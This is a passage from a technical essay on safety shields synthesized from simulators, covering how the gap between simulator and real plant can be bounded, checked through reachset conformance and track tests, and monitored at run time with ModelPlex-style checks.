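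Neither remedy helps when a broken actuator leaves no winning strategy, as with the player's broken bat. The extra state would help a car that has lost one of its two brake circuits, provided that something detects the fault while the car is driving.

When LiDAR rays are missing, a useful bound has to apply to the estimated position. A bound on the rays themselves would be far too large, because a missing ray is recorded as 5 m, the scanner's maximum range in the 2019 study, even if the wall is half a metre away.

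Both remedies require someone to know about the omission. Measured one-step gaps can include the effect of an unknown variable, but only if the measurements cover the histories in which that variable matters, such as a switch from accelerating to braking.

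## Can the gap be bounded and built into the shield?

If engineers have established that the plant's next state never differs from the simulator's by more than $\varepsilon$ in any dimension, the synthesis method needs only one change. For each simulated run, it draws a box extending $\varepsilon$ in each direction from the end point and records every cell the box touches, rather than only the cell containing the end point.

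### Inflating the successors

The box has to cover the gap and also the states between the sample points. With $n$ evenly spaced points per dimension in a cell of width $\gamma$, no state in the cell is further than $\gamma/(2(n-1))$ from the nearest sample in any dimension. Suppose also that one control period of simulation moves two nearby states apart by at most a factor $L$, called a Lipschitz constant. Then it is enough for the box to extend in each direction by

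$$r = \varepsilon + \frac{L\gamma}{2(n-1)}.$$

To see why, take any state $x$ in the cell and its nearest sample $x_i$. The simulated successors of $x$ and $x_i$ differ by at most $L\gamma/(2(n-1))$, and the real successor of $x$ differs from its simulated one by at most $\varepsilon$. The real successor therefore lies in the box around the simulated successor of $x_i$, and its cell is in the table. This satisfies the transfer condition, so a plant that starts in a winning cell is safe at every decision, with no time limit. The same argument works for a simulator that draws random numbers if the random value is treated as an extra dimension to sample.

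Comparing pairs of simulated runs gives only a lower limit on the constant $L$, because some untested pair may move apart faster. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) describes how to estimate such a growth bound from a finite number of trajectories, and derives how many trajectories are needed for a given confidence.

For the bouncing ball there is no such $L$. Two balls that start the period in nearly the same state can end it with velocities 20 m/s apart if only one has bounced. A real ball that lands a millisecond later than the simulated one can differ from it by just as much. A single box covering both outcomes stretches from fast falling to fast rising at ground level, so it contains the dead zone and the cell would be lost in the game. The designer would need two small boxes, one for the ball that has bounced and one for the ball that is about to. A black-box simulator's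 output doesn't show that a bounce is near, but running it for slightly longer and shorter periods should reveal it.

### What the boxes cost

With cells 0.02 wide and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the box around one simulated end point is 0.1 wide even without the margin for unsampled states. It touches six cells in each dimension, so one sample reaches 36 cells in two dimensions instead of one, 1,296 in four, and 46,656 in six. Storage is not a big problem, because two corners describe a box. Halving the cell width raises the two-dimensional count from 36 to 121, but the cells cover roughly the same area.

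The earlier cell, with heights from 5.00 to 5.02 m and upward velocities from 2.08 to 2.10 m/s, has five true successors without a hit. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and four sample points per dimension, the inflated table lists 49.

The main drawback is the loss of winning cells. By the rough estimate given earlier, the ball gains at most 0.5 m/s from one pass to the next, and rounding to 0.02-wide cells uses up about 0.3 m/s of that, assuming each period's rounding takes 0.01 from both height and speed. An adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ can take five times as much, or about 1.5 m/s per pass, so no winning cells would remain. By the same estimate, the ball can tolerate an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.007, a third of a cell. Halving the cell width raises this limit to about 0.012, because rounding then uses up less of the gain.

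### Has anyone built such a shield?

Neither the 2023 algorithm nor UPPAAL COSHY, both by Brorholt and colleagues, adds a margin of this kind. No published shield synthesized from simulator samples appears to include a bound on the gap between simulator and plant, although other methods contain parts of the construction.

*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that handles the unsampled states. The tool needs a Lipschitz constant and a simulator that can start from any state. It draws random samples in each cell and inflates every successor to a box large enough to cover the successors of all the other states in the cell. It then counts how many boxes certainly reach each cell and how many possibly do, as the drone method did for an uncertain mass, to get an interval for each transition probability. Each interval has a small chance of being wrong. DARSY divides the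 total permitted chance of error by the number of intervals, so that all of them are right at once with the chosen confidence.

The result is a policy with a guaranteed probability of success, rather than a shield that lets a learner choose among safe actions. The guarantee applies to whatever system produced the samples, which in the published benchmarks is a simulator. Badings, Gracia and their co-authors point out that the method would accept experimental data instead. That would eliminate the gap, but the data would have to cover every cell under every action. Their pendulum example has 40,000 cells and three torques, so repeating each combination a hundred times would take 12 million experiments.

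Reed and Lahijanian (2024) come closest to an inflated shield in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*. They fit a statistical model to observed transitions and derive a bound on its one-step error, which is larger where data are scarce. The grid abstraction uses the worst error in each cell, and the shield removes every action that could push the probability of a violation above a threshold. If the observations came from the plant, this error bound would be the $\varepsilon$ that the construction needs. In their most realistic test, with a six-dimensional spacecraft, the observations came from a flight-approved physics simulator. The bound also requires a limit on how irregular the unknown dynamics can be, measured in a function space the designer picks. The designer has to assume this limit because no finite set of observations can establish it.

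### Measuring the gap on two robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured a one-step gap on hardware. Their model was a unicycle, a point that drives forward and turns. The plants were a four-legged robot and a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech.

A walking robot has many more variables than a unicycle, so they first define how to compare the two. A map $M_x$ reduces the robot's full state to position and heading. A second map turns a unicycle command into motor commands; for the quadruped this is its walking controller. Let $O(x_0, \hat u)$ be the reduced state observed one model step after the robot starts in $x_0$ with command $\hat u$, and let $\hat f$ be the model. The gap is a number $\Lambda$ such that

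$$\Lambda \ge \left\lVert O(x_0, \hat u) - \hat f(M_x(x_0), \hat u) \right\rVert$$

for every starting state and command. Nobody can test them all, so Akella and his co-authors draw $N$ random pairs of state and command and take the largest observed error, $\Lambda_N$, as the bound.

They prove that, with confidence $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$, a new random pair exceeds $\Lambda_N$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Here $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not a distance. The bound can be too low only if all $N$ samples miss the fraction $\varepsilon$ of pairs with the largest errors, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is the same calculation as for a million safe test games, except that the samples come from a real robot.

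For the Robotarium, 600 samples gave a bound of 0.198. With $\varepsilon = 0.005$, this bound holds for at least 99.5% of random pairs with confidence $1 - 0.995^{600}$, or 95%. It was also above the 99.5th percentile of the full set of 2,400 observations. For the quadruped, 100 samples gave a bound that holds for at least 97% of random pairs with the same confidence.

Next they added a random disturbance of up to the measured size to every step of the model, and adjusted a controller until it passed several hundred random simulated scenarios. They then ran it on the robots, which had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. All 40 trials on the Robotarium and all 10 on the quadruped succeeded, with no retuning. These trials alone rule out failure rates above 7% and 26%, respectively, at 95% confidence. Those bounds are weak compared with what a million simulated games can give, but the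 robot trials could have exposed a wrong model.

### From one step to a whole run

A bound that holds for 99.5% of steps gives only a weak guarantee for a run of many steps. Akella and colleagues scored their simulated scenarios over 200 steps. If errors are independent, the probability that all 200 stay within the bound is $0.995^{200}$, or about 37%. If they are not, there is no guarantee for the whole run, because the 0.5% chances of exceeding the bound could add up to 100%.

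This doesn't mean that 63% of runs end in a crash, because an error above the bound may be only slightly above it or may occur far from any obstacle. But the induction behind the shield needs every step to stay within the bound, so in most runs it would fail at some step. The risk budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues don't help much either, because a budget of 1% is used up after two steps if the shield has to treat every excess as a possible violation.

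More samples would help. For 99% over 200 steps, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.00005, which takes some 60,000 samples at the same confidence. Each sample in the Robotarium procedure included 50 time steps under a constant command, so collecting them would take over 27 hours of motion, plus the drives between starting points, which is tedious but feasible for a small robot. No such number of samples is large enough for a shield that is supposed to work for years.

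The probability also applies to the distribution the samples came from. Akella and his co-authors sent the robot to a uniformly random point, stopped it, and gave it a uniformly random command. A controller doesn't reach states or choose commands that way. Suppose the error exceeds 0.198 in every hard turn at full speed and nowhere else, and such turns make up 0.5% of the random pairs. If the controller makes such a turn in 10% of its steps, the bound fails in those steps, even though the theorem is correct.

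Learned controllers make this more likely because they tend to stay near the edge of what the shield allows. Starting from rest also leaves out histories such as a direct switch from a left turn to a right turn, where a delayed motor would show the largest error. Akella and his co-authors expect much of the future work to be designing the sampling distribution.

Sampling from runs of the actual controller under the actual shield creates the same circular dependency as with the taxiing aircraft, because new measurements change the shield, which changes the states the controller visits. A bound that holds for every state and action avoids this dependency.

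### Bounds that vary with state and action

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, aim for such a bound. They also replace the single number by a function $\gamma_i(x,u)$ for each dimension $i$, so that the allowance can be small where the model is good. (This $\gamma$ is an error bound, not a cell width.) Let $f$ be a simple mathematical model and $\hat f$ a detailed simulator. The goal is

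$$|\hat f_i(x,u) - f_i(x,u)| \le \gamma_i(x,u) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } u.$$

The method uses sample states chosen so that every state lies within distance $\rho$ of a sample, and runs the simulator and the real plant for one step from each sample under each input. It then fits a function $q_i^\top p_i(x,u)$, where $p_i$ contains terms picked in advance, such as $x_1^2$ or $u$, and $q_i$ contains their coefficients. An optimizer minimizes the function's largest value at the samples while keeping the function above the observed gap at every sample.

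For the states in between, they use Lipschitz constants again. If the gap changes by at most $L_1$ per unit of distance and the fitted function by at most $L_2$, then

$$\gamma_i(x,u) = q_i^\top p_i(x,u) + (L_1 + L_2)\rho$$

is a valid bound everywhere. It does not depend on how often a controller visits a state. Sangeerth and his co-authors speak of "100% correctness guarantees", but they estimate the Lipschitz constants from a finite number of runs, so the guarantee is only as good as that estimate.

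They used the bound much as in an inflated shield, solving for a controller that works for every next state within $\gamma$ of the model's prediction. In one task, run in the physics engine PyBullet, the controller designed without the bound let a pendulum leave its given limits. The controller designed with the bound kept the pendulum within them, but it worked from a smaller set of starting states. In the simulator Gazebo, a wheeled Turtlebot hit an obstacle when its controller was designed without the bound and reached its target when the bound was included.

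A fixed list of terms may fit the gap badly. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) instead uses a neural network, which can take almost any shape. This flexibility requires a larger margin to cover the points between samples. For a wheeled robot that can move sideways, the paper allows the network a Lipschitz constant of 10. The network's values stay below 0.11 m, but the Lipschitz terms add about 0.2 m.

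Both versions assume a deterministic simulator. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a Turtlebot controller built with the 2024 bound in a Gazebo simulation with random noise, which violates that assumption. The controller collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting state. With a new bound that accounts for the noise, none of the 1,000 runs ended in a collision, and the paper states a guarantee of 95.95%.

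### Does the 95.95% hold up?

The improvement in Gazebo is real, since 1,000 runs without a collision put the collision rate from that starting state below 0.3% at 95% confidence. The guarantee is separate from this result because it is not a probability of avoiding collisions.

The new function bounds $|\mathbb{E}[\hat f_i(x,u,w)] - f_i(x,u)|$, where $w$ is the noise, so it restricts only the average next state. Individual next states can lie much further from $f_i(x,u)$. If half the runs pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight through it. The average path can also be safe when individual runs are unsafe. A shield must account for every successor. Sangeerth and colleagues state that the theorem covers only the expected trajectory and leave the true one to future work.

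The 95.95% is a confidence that the bound on the average is correct. To compute it, they estimate each average from $\hat N = 1{,}000$ simulated steps and apply Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an estimate is far off when the variance is at most $\hat M$. The permitted chances of error in each dimension are

$$\beta_1 = \frac{\hat M}{\delta_1^2 \hat N}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{2\hat M}{\delta_2^2 \hat N},$$

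where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are allowances that make the bound larger.

The stated values for the two position coordinates are $\hat M = 0.007$ and $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.01$. With these, the formulas give 0.07 and 0.14, but the printed values are 0.0028 and 0.0056, which would be right for allowances of 0.05. Adding up the chances of error for all three dimensions using the stated inputs lowers the guarantee from 95.95% to about 57%. The printed bound of 0.112 m fits neither version but matches $\delta_2 = 0.1$, which would make the guarantee about 85%.

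A deeper problem is that the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one pair of state and input at a time, then treats the supremum of these separate probabilities as the probability that the bound holds for all pairs at once. That doesn't follow. If each of several towns has a 7% chance of rain, the chance that they all stay dry can be lower than 93%. DARSY avoids this by dividing the permitted error among all its intervals.

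The difference is large because there are so many pairs. The Turtlebot's state space measures 4 m by 4 m by a full circle of headings, and the stated $\rho$ is 0.017. Covering that space takes at least 4.9 million sample states, judging by volume alone. With 441 inputs that makes over two billion pairs, and a 7% chance of error for each would permit 150 million wrong estimates. A sharper inequality could fix this. If the noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning large deviations are about as rare as under a normal distribution, roughly 3,500 repeats per pair would cover all the sampled pairs at once. Sangeerth and his co-authors mention sub-Gaussian analysis as future work.

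The reported data collection time seems too short for these numbers. Two billion pairs with 1,000 repeats each make two trillion simulated steps, and finishing them in the reported 8.7 hours on one desktop computer would require almost 70 million steps per second. Perhaps far fewer positions were sampled, since a robot on a flat floor behaves the same everywhere, but the paper doesn't say so. For the 2024 pendulum, covering the two dimensions takes about 26,000 states and 25 torques, which fits the reported 1.9 hours.

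Finally, none of the three gap-function papers compares anything with a physical system. They measure the gap between a simple model and Gazebo or PyBullet, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. A shield built in Gazebo instead needs a bound on the gap between Gazebo and the real plant. The method would work just as well with the shield's simulator as $f$ and the plant as $\hat f$, but this would require starting the real pendulum from 26,000 prescribed combinations of angle and speed, 25 times each. The papers list measuring the gap with real-world data as future work.

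### Bounds larger than the robot's own steps

Even if every bound were correct, a shield could use it only if the controller could counteract an error of that size in every period. One way to check this is to compare the bounds with how far each robot can move in one step.

| Source | Robot and step length | Furthest commanded move | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akella and colleagues | Robotarium robot, 0.033 s | 0.0066 m and 0.10 rad | 0.198, position and heading combined |
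| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2024 | Turtlebot in Gazebo, 0.01 s | 0.01 m | About 0.063 m per axis |
| Sangeerth and Jagtap | Sideways-moving robot in Gazebo, 0.3 s | 0.3 m per axis | Up to about 0.31 m per axis |
| Sangeerth and colleagues, 2026 | Turtlebot in Gazebo, 0.01 s | 0.01 m | About 0.112 m per axis, average only |

In every row, the bound is larger than the furthest move. In a worst-case game, an adversary with the 2024 Turtlebot bound could push the robot back 6 cm each time it drives forward 1 cm, so no controller could guarantee reaching the target or avoiding the obstacles. The pendulum has the same problem, because the largest torque changes its speed by 0.018 rad/s per step and the bound allows errors of about 0.05. Yet Sangeerth and his co-authors report that their synthesis tool found controllers in both cases. They omit the implementation details for lack of space, so it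 isn't clear how the calculation used the bound.

The Robotarium result is puzzling in a similar way. A robot would have to move at 6 m/s, thirty times its top speed, to be 0.198 m out of position after 0.033 seconds, so most of the measured error is presumably in the heading. But the published formula draws the disturbance from a ball that treats metres and radians alike, which would move the simulated robot about 12 cm sideways in a typical step. It is hard to see how any controller could steer between obstacles on a grid of 40 cm squares under those conditions, let alone succeed 99% of the time. Akella et al. may have scaled the disturbance in a way the formula doesn't show. In any case, they drew it at random, so pushes in different directions partly cancel, whereas the adversary in a safety game would push towards the nearest obstacle every time.

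Some of this excess is avoidable. Separate bounds for position and heading would stop a heading error from counting as a jump in position. A longer control period may also help if the error comes mostly from the position sensor, because the error stays about the same size while the distance the robot can drive grows in proportion to the period.

In the simulated studies, much of the bound is an allowance for limited sampling rather than a measured difference. Judging by the fitted coefficients, the average next states of the 2026 Turtlebot's model and simulator differed by about a millimetre at most. Nearly all of the 0.112 m bound allows for the limited number of runs. About two thirds of the 2025 bound covers states between the samples, as does over four fifths of the 2024 pendulum's bound on speed when it hangs straight down. Denser sampling would shrink these parts, but it is much harder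 on a plant than in a simulator.

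## How is a simulator checked against the plant, and what does passing show?

Bounding the gap for every state and action takes a huge number of experiments. A much easier check is to run the plant a few dozen times, give the model the same starting states and commands, and see whether its predictions cover what the plant did. The best-developed version of this check is reachset conformance, largely the work of Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich.

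Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, define it for test cases, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of inputs. Let $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S)$ be the set of outputs that a system $S$ can produce at step $k$ of test case $m$. A model $S_M$ conforms to a target system $S_T$ if

$$\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}(S_M) \quad \text{for all possible test cases } m \text{ and all steps } k.$$

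If the model can produce every output the plant can, then a model with no unsafe outputs means the plant has none either. This condition is also necessary for every safety rule to carry over from the model to the plant. If the plant could produce an output that the model can't, a rule forbidding only that output would hold for the model and fail for the plant.

For a shield, the relevant test lasts one control period and the output is the full state. Conformance means that every real next state is one the model can produce. If the model conforms and the successor table includes the cell of every next state the model can produce, the table satisfies the transfer condition.

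Nobody can run every possible test, and Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that engineers can check conformance on samples but can't prove it in general. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, include this limit in their definition, which requires only that the model's reachable sets contain the measurements from the tests performed. So "reachset conformant" can mean that a model covers everything the plant will ever do, or only that it covers the recordings.

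Long recordings can also hide errors that matter to a shield. Suppose a model lets the ball's velocity in flight deviate from the prediction by up to 0.02 m/s per control period. After ten periods, the model allows a deviation of up to 0.2 m/s in either direction. If a real ball follows the prediction for nine periods and then loses 0.15 m/s in the tenth, its velocity is still within that range, even though the loss exceeds the limit for one period. The full definition would catch this error because one of its infinitely many tests starts at the end of the ninth period. A designer with only a few recordings should restart the model from the measured state in every period.

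### From one trajectory to a set

An ordinary, deterministic simulator returns a single trajectory, so its set of outputs at each step is one point. Real measurements never match that point exactly, and if the plant behaves slightly differently when someone repeats a test, no single trajectory can match both runs. The simulator therefore fails the check, however good it is, until someone adds uncertainty to it.

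*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this in three steps. First, the engineer chooses a nominal model, either from physics or by fitting equations to data. Second, the engineer adds bounded unknowns $w$ to the equations, for example in a gain, the starting state or a sensor reading. These unknowns may take any value in a set $\mathcal{W}$ at every time step.

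The third step looks for the smallest $\mathcal{W}$ that explains the recordings:

$$\min_{\mathcal{W}} \sum_{m,k} \text{size}\big(\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_k^{(m)} \in \mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)} \text{ for all recorded } m \text{ and } k,$$

where $y_k^{(m)}$ is the measured output and $\mathcal{Y}_k^{(m)}$ the model's reachable set. In the simplest version, $\mathcal{W}$ is a box and the unknowns are its half-widths. If the engineer also linearizes the model around its nominal trajectory, this becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

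For the ball in flight, with one unknown added to the velocity and tests that last one period, the smallest half-width that covers the recordings is the largest absolute error. Errors of −0.021, −0.018 and 0.004 m/s give a half-width of 0.021 m/s. Minimizing the set of allowed errors keeps the model useful but leaves at least one recording exactly on the edge, with no margin for a slightly more extreme run.

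### Two robots and a wooden board

The method must handle contact to help with systems like the bouncing ball. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) was the first to apply it to robots with hybrid dynamics. Its model has one mode for free motion and one for contact, both with linear equations, and adds uncertainty to the motion, the sensor readings and the jump between modes.

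In the experiment, two robot arms with three joints each came down on a wooden board and then lifted off it. Each arm ran seven two-second motions five times, with impact speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s. Sensors recorded position and contact force 1,000 times per second.

Tang and Althoff identified a model of the first arm from its ten runs at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The model's sets also enclosed every measurement from the 15 runs at 0.125, 0.15 and 0.175 m/s, which they had not used to identify it. At 0.25 m/s, faster than the arm's normal working range, the impact tilted the arm's mounting and the measurements left the sets. The model has no variable for a tilting mount, and the ten slower runs had not shown that one was needed.

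Adding a single run at 0.25 m/s to the data was enough to enclose the other fast runs too. But it widened the allowance for error in the force reading from about ±154 to ±240 newtons, which is large compared with their example safety limit of 300 newtons. They then tried to cover the second arm by adding one of its runs to the first arm's ten. This mostly worked, but at 0.1 m/s some position readings were up to 0.2 mm outside the set for 0.05 seconds.

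These results are good evidence for interpolating within the tested range, but the failure at 0.25 m/s is a reason for caution about extrapolating beyond it. A shield designer should therefore test the most extreme states and actions the shield would allow, though people may be reluctant to try these on an expensive robot.

In the identified model, nearly all the variation during contact comes from the sensors and the initial jump, and almost none from the motion. Where the variation comes from makes no difference when checking whether the force reading stays below a limit, but it matters for a shield, which must account for sensor error when looking up the current cell and for disturbed motion in the successor table. The recordings alone may not show which of the two caused a mismatch.

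### Eight stops on a brake test bench

Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car brake, whose friction depends on temperature, moisture, corrosion and earlier use. Each of their eight tests began with gentler braking to condition the surfaces. They then braked hard once from 100 km/h and recorded pressure and torque over 1.5 seconds. The tests differed in temperature and in whether the surfaces were dry, wet or corroded.

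No single deterministic model fitted all of this data well. A model fitted jointly to six of the tests had more than seven times the mean-square pressure error of any model fitted to one test. Even with coarse categories, fitting a separate model to every combination of conditions would take 96 models. With six bounded unknowns added, the joint model enclosed all six tests and the two held-back tests. The held-back tests were fairly easy, though, because they recombined temperatures and surface conditions that the other six had already covered.

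The method also comes with a statistical guarantee. If $n_{\text{params}}$ is the number of values identified from $n_{\text{m}}$ tests, then the probability that the model's sets enclose a new test from beginning to end is, on average, at least

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{params}}}{n_{\text{m}} + 1}.$$

This bound comes from identifying the set from the new test and the $n_{\text{m}}$ old ones together. Roughly speaking, each identified value depends on at most one test at the edge of the set, so at most $n_{\text{params}}$ tests affect the set. If the new test isn't one of them, the old tests alone would give the same set, which therefore encloses the new test. Each test is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new test affects the set is at most $n_{\text{params}}/(n_{\text{m}}+1)$.

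For the brake, six half-widths and six tests give a guarantee of $1 - 6/7$, or about 14%. If the six nominal values fitted to the same tests also count, the bound falls below zero. Counting only the half-widths, a 95% guarantee would take 119 tests. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are enough only to demonstrate the workflow, and that a useful guarantee would need many more.

Unlike the sampled gap bounds for single steps, this guarantee covers a whole run. But at 95%, one stop in twenty could still leave the predicted set. The guarantee is also an average over possible collections of test data, so coverage can fall below 95% for an unlucky collection. It also requires the new test to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning it comes from the same mix of conditions and commands. All eight stops used the same commanded pressure of 54 bar, so the guarantee wouldn't cover a controller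 that pumps the brake.

### Assembling a model from tested parts

The main theoretical result of the brake study is that a model composed of conformant parts is itself conformant. For example, a hydraulic unit produces pressure, and friction surfaces turn that pressure into torque. If the hydraulic model's output set contains the real pressure, then the friction model's input set does too, and because the friction model also conforms, its output set contains the real torque. The same reasoning works for parts in parallel and, one time step after another, for feedback loops in which each input depends only on earlier outputs.

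Checking each part separately could save a great deal of testing. Five parts with four versions each make 1,024 possible systems but only 20 part versions to test. Engineers can also include a supplier's component without knowing what is inside it. Lützow and colleagues showed this by modelling the hydraulic unit with a small neural network, adding uncertainty to it, and connecting it to a separate friction model. The combined model enclosed the measured torque, but its sets were wider than those of the model that used physical knowledge of the whole brake.

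The statistical guarantee also carries over, because the individual parts' chances of missing add up to at most the sum in the formula. But the number of identified values grows with each part. The neural-network model has 18 half-widths and the friction model has three, so with eight tests the formula gives $1 - 21/9$, which guarantees nothing. Reaching 95% would take 419 tests. Each part's tests must also resemble what the part will experience in the assembled system, which is hard to arrange before the system exists.

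Models need updating when the plant changes, and the method can do this by adjusting only $\mathcal{W}$. If new data arrive from an unchanged plant, the new set must contain the old one. If the plant has changed, the new set $\mathcal{W}'$ need only contain a shrunken copy $\lambda\mathcal{W}$ of the old one, where a smaller $\lambda$ means less trust in the old data. Before new data arrive, engineers can widen the set by a margin they choose, which is sensible but carries no statistical guarantee.

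Lützow and colleagues tested an update by doubling a gain in the brake's pressure controller. In the next stop, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed and was outside the model's set for part of the time between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. They used this stop to update the model with $\lambda = 0.99$, and the new set enclosed the whole stop. The optimization requires the set to enclose every recording it uses, so only further stops could test the updated model.

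They also write that the approach handles hardware changes, but every recording came from the same disc and pad, and the one change they tested was in software. For a new caliper or hydraulic unit, they propose replacing the fixed piston area or delay with a range, much like the drone's uncertain mass.

### A pedestrian dummy on a test track

Conformance compares trajectories, but many engineers are more interested in whether a run that is safe in the simulator is also safe in reality. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with a full-size car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, and turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and walked on. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of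 each other.

They built a detailed virtual copy of the site and simulated 1,294 variations of the scenario, of which about 2% were unsafe. From these they chose two unsafe variations, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. They ran each of the seven several times on the track, 23 runs in total.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
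| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Safe in simulation | 1 | 14 |

The simulator was good at finding unsafe runs. Of the eight runs it predicted to be unsafe, five were, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Five failures in eight runs is impressive given that a typical run takes 10 to 15 minutes and setting up takes eight people half a day.

A shield depends on the second row because it allows actions that look safe in simulation. Of the 15 runs predicted to be safe, 14 (93%) were safe in reality. With so few runs, a true failure rate of up to 28% is compatible with this result at 95% confidence. The one unsafe run was a near miss, with a distance of 1.94 m where the simulator had predicted 5.85 m.

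Even a small failure rate in this row can produce many real failures, because nearly all simulated runs are safe. If the rates in the table applied to all 1,294 variations, about five in six real failures would occur in variations that passed in simulation. The true share is probably lower, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately chose three of their five safe variations from near the edge.

Fremont and colleagues also compared the trajectories. For four track runs, they measured what the dummy and the car actually did at the start, then simulated the runs again under those conditions. They computed the Skorokhod distance, which is the largest deviation between two trajectories in space or time. A small enough bound on this distance would let safety guarantees carry over from simulation to reality. The average distances were between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds, which is far too large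 for a safety rule that concerns 2.5 m. They conclude that their simulator isn't yet accurate enough to derive guarantees about the real car.

### Errors in both directions

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a newer comparison with a small car in an indoor laboratory. One controller steered directly from camera images, and another used LiDAR to locate obstacles and planned a path around them. The study used ordinary simulation and also a mixed-reality setup, in which the real car drove while software added virtual objects to the data from its real sensors.

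| Controller and setting | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacle course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| LiDAR, obstacle course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

So on the same course, the same simulator produced far too many failures for one controller and far too few for the other. In the remaining settings, neither controller failed in any environment.

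When the LiDAR controller received the true obstacle positions, it stopped failing in reality too, so its failures came from perception. A shield on this car would rely on the same sensors. The simulated car's turning circle was also 45% too small to the left but only 14% too small to the right, so changing a single steering parameter would not have fixed both.

An earlier study, *Mind the Gap!* (2021), shows how overall failure rates can hide such errors. Three neural networks drove a small car with one camera around a track while software corrupted its images. The networks completed similar numbers of laps without leaving the track, 88 of 285 in simulation and 79 in reality. But with blurred images, one of them completed 15 of 25 laps in simulation and only seven in reality. With fog, frost, snow or rain added to the images, the same network completed one of 20 laps in simulation and four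 in reality. Another network, given images designed to mislead it, completed four of 12 laps in simulation and all 12 in reality.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the gap and found that only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. They call for more paired tests that separate routine scenarios from those near the limit and report all four combinations of passing and failing, as in the test-track table. They point out that a better sensor model or a more realistic image may not change the verdict, while a small timing error can reverse it if the car is close to the point where it must brake.

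### Do official guidelines demand a bound?

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle regulations, has published guidelines, known as NATM, for assessing automated driving. They cover how to evaluate the "virtual toolchain", meaning the simulator and the software around it. The international standard ISO 21448 covers the safety assessment of automated driving systems more generally.

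According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, both provide a context for judging simulation evidence against the claim it is meant to support. But they leave it to future research to turn the assessment objectives into measurable criteria, including which discrepancies are acceptable and how to set the limits by experiment. This suggests that neither document requires a numerical bound like the $\varepsilon$ of an inflated shield. A manufacturer would instead have to justify why its simulator is good enough for a particular use.

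Engineers in industry seem to think about simulators in much the same way. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is an interview study across several companies. Its participants said that the accuracy a simulator needs depends on its purpose. They also said that evidence from simulation doesn't always transfer reliably to vehicles on the road, and that lighting, shadows and sensor behavior are among the effects that are costly or difficult to reproduce.

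Judging a simulator by its purpose makes sense, but it sets a high standard for shields. The GoMentum simulator was good enough to choose which tests to run on the track, where a wrong prediction would at worst waste a test or damage a dummy. Shield synthesis uses the simulator to determine what the controller may do in hundreds of thousands of cells, most of which nobody will test on the plant.

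## Can observing the plant during operation correct the shield?

A controller measures the plant's state at every decision, so after each control period it can check whether the simulator allows the transition from the old state to the new one under the action taken. This kind of run-time check is called a model monitor.

### Checking the choice and checking the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from the premise that any model of a physical system deviates from the real one. The method takes a hybrid system already proved safe and derives two formulas for a program to evaluate during operation. The controller monitor tests whether the safety proof covers the controller's choice. The model monitor tests whether the model could have produced the transition that the sensors just recorded. As long as both formulas are true, the proof applies to the current run of the real system.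 In their slides on the method, they add a third question, whether the system will stay safe until the next control cycle.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives both formulas for a ball that bounces without a player and, to keep the notation short, loses no speed. Let $x$ and $v$ be the height and velocity before a step, and $x^+$ and $v^+$ the values after it. The only "controller" here is the bounce rule, so its monitor is

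$$(x = 0 \wedge v^+ = -v \;\vee\; x > 0 \wedge v^+ = v) \wedge x^+ = x.$$

On the ground the velocity must flip sign exactly, and in the air the rule must leave it alone. The core of the model monitor is the equation

$$2g(x^+ - x) = v^2 - (v^+)^2,$$

which holds if the ball trades height for speed without losing energy.

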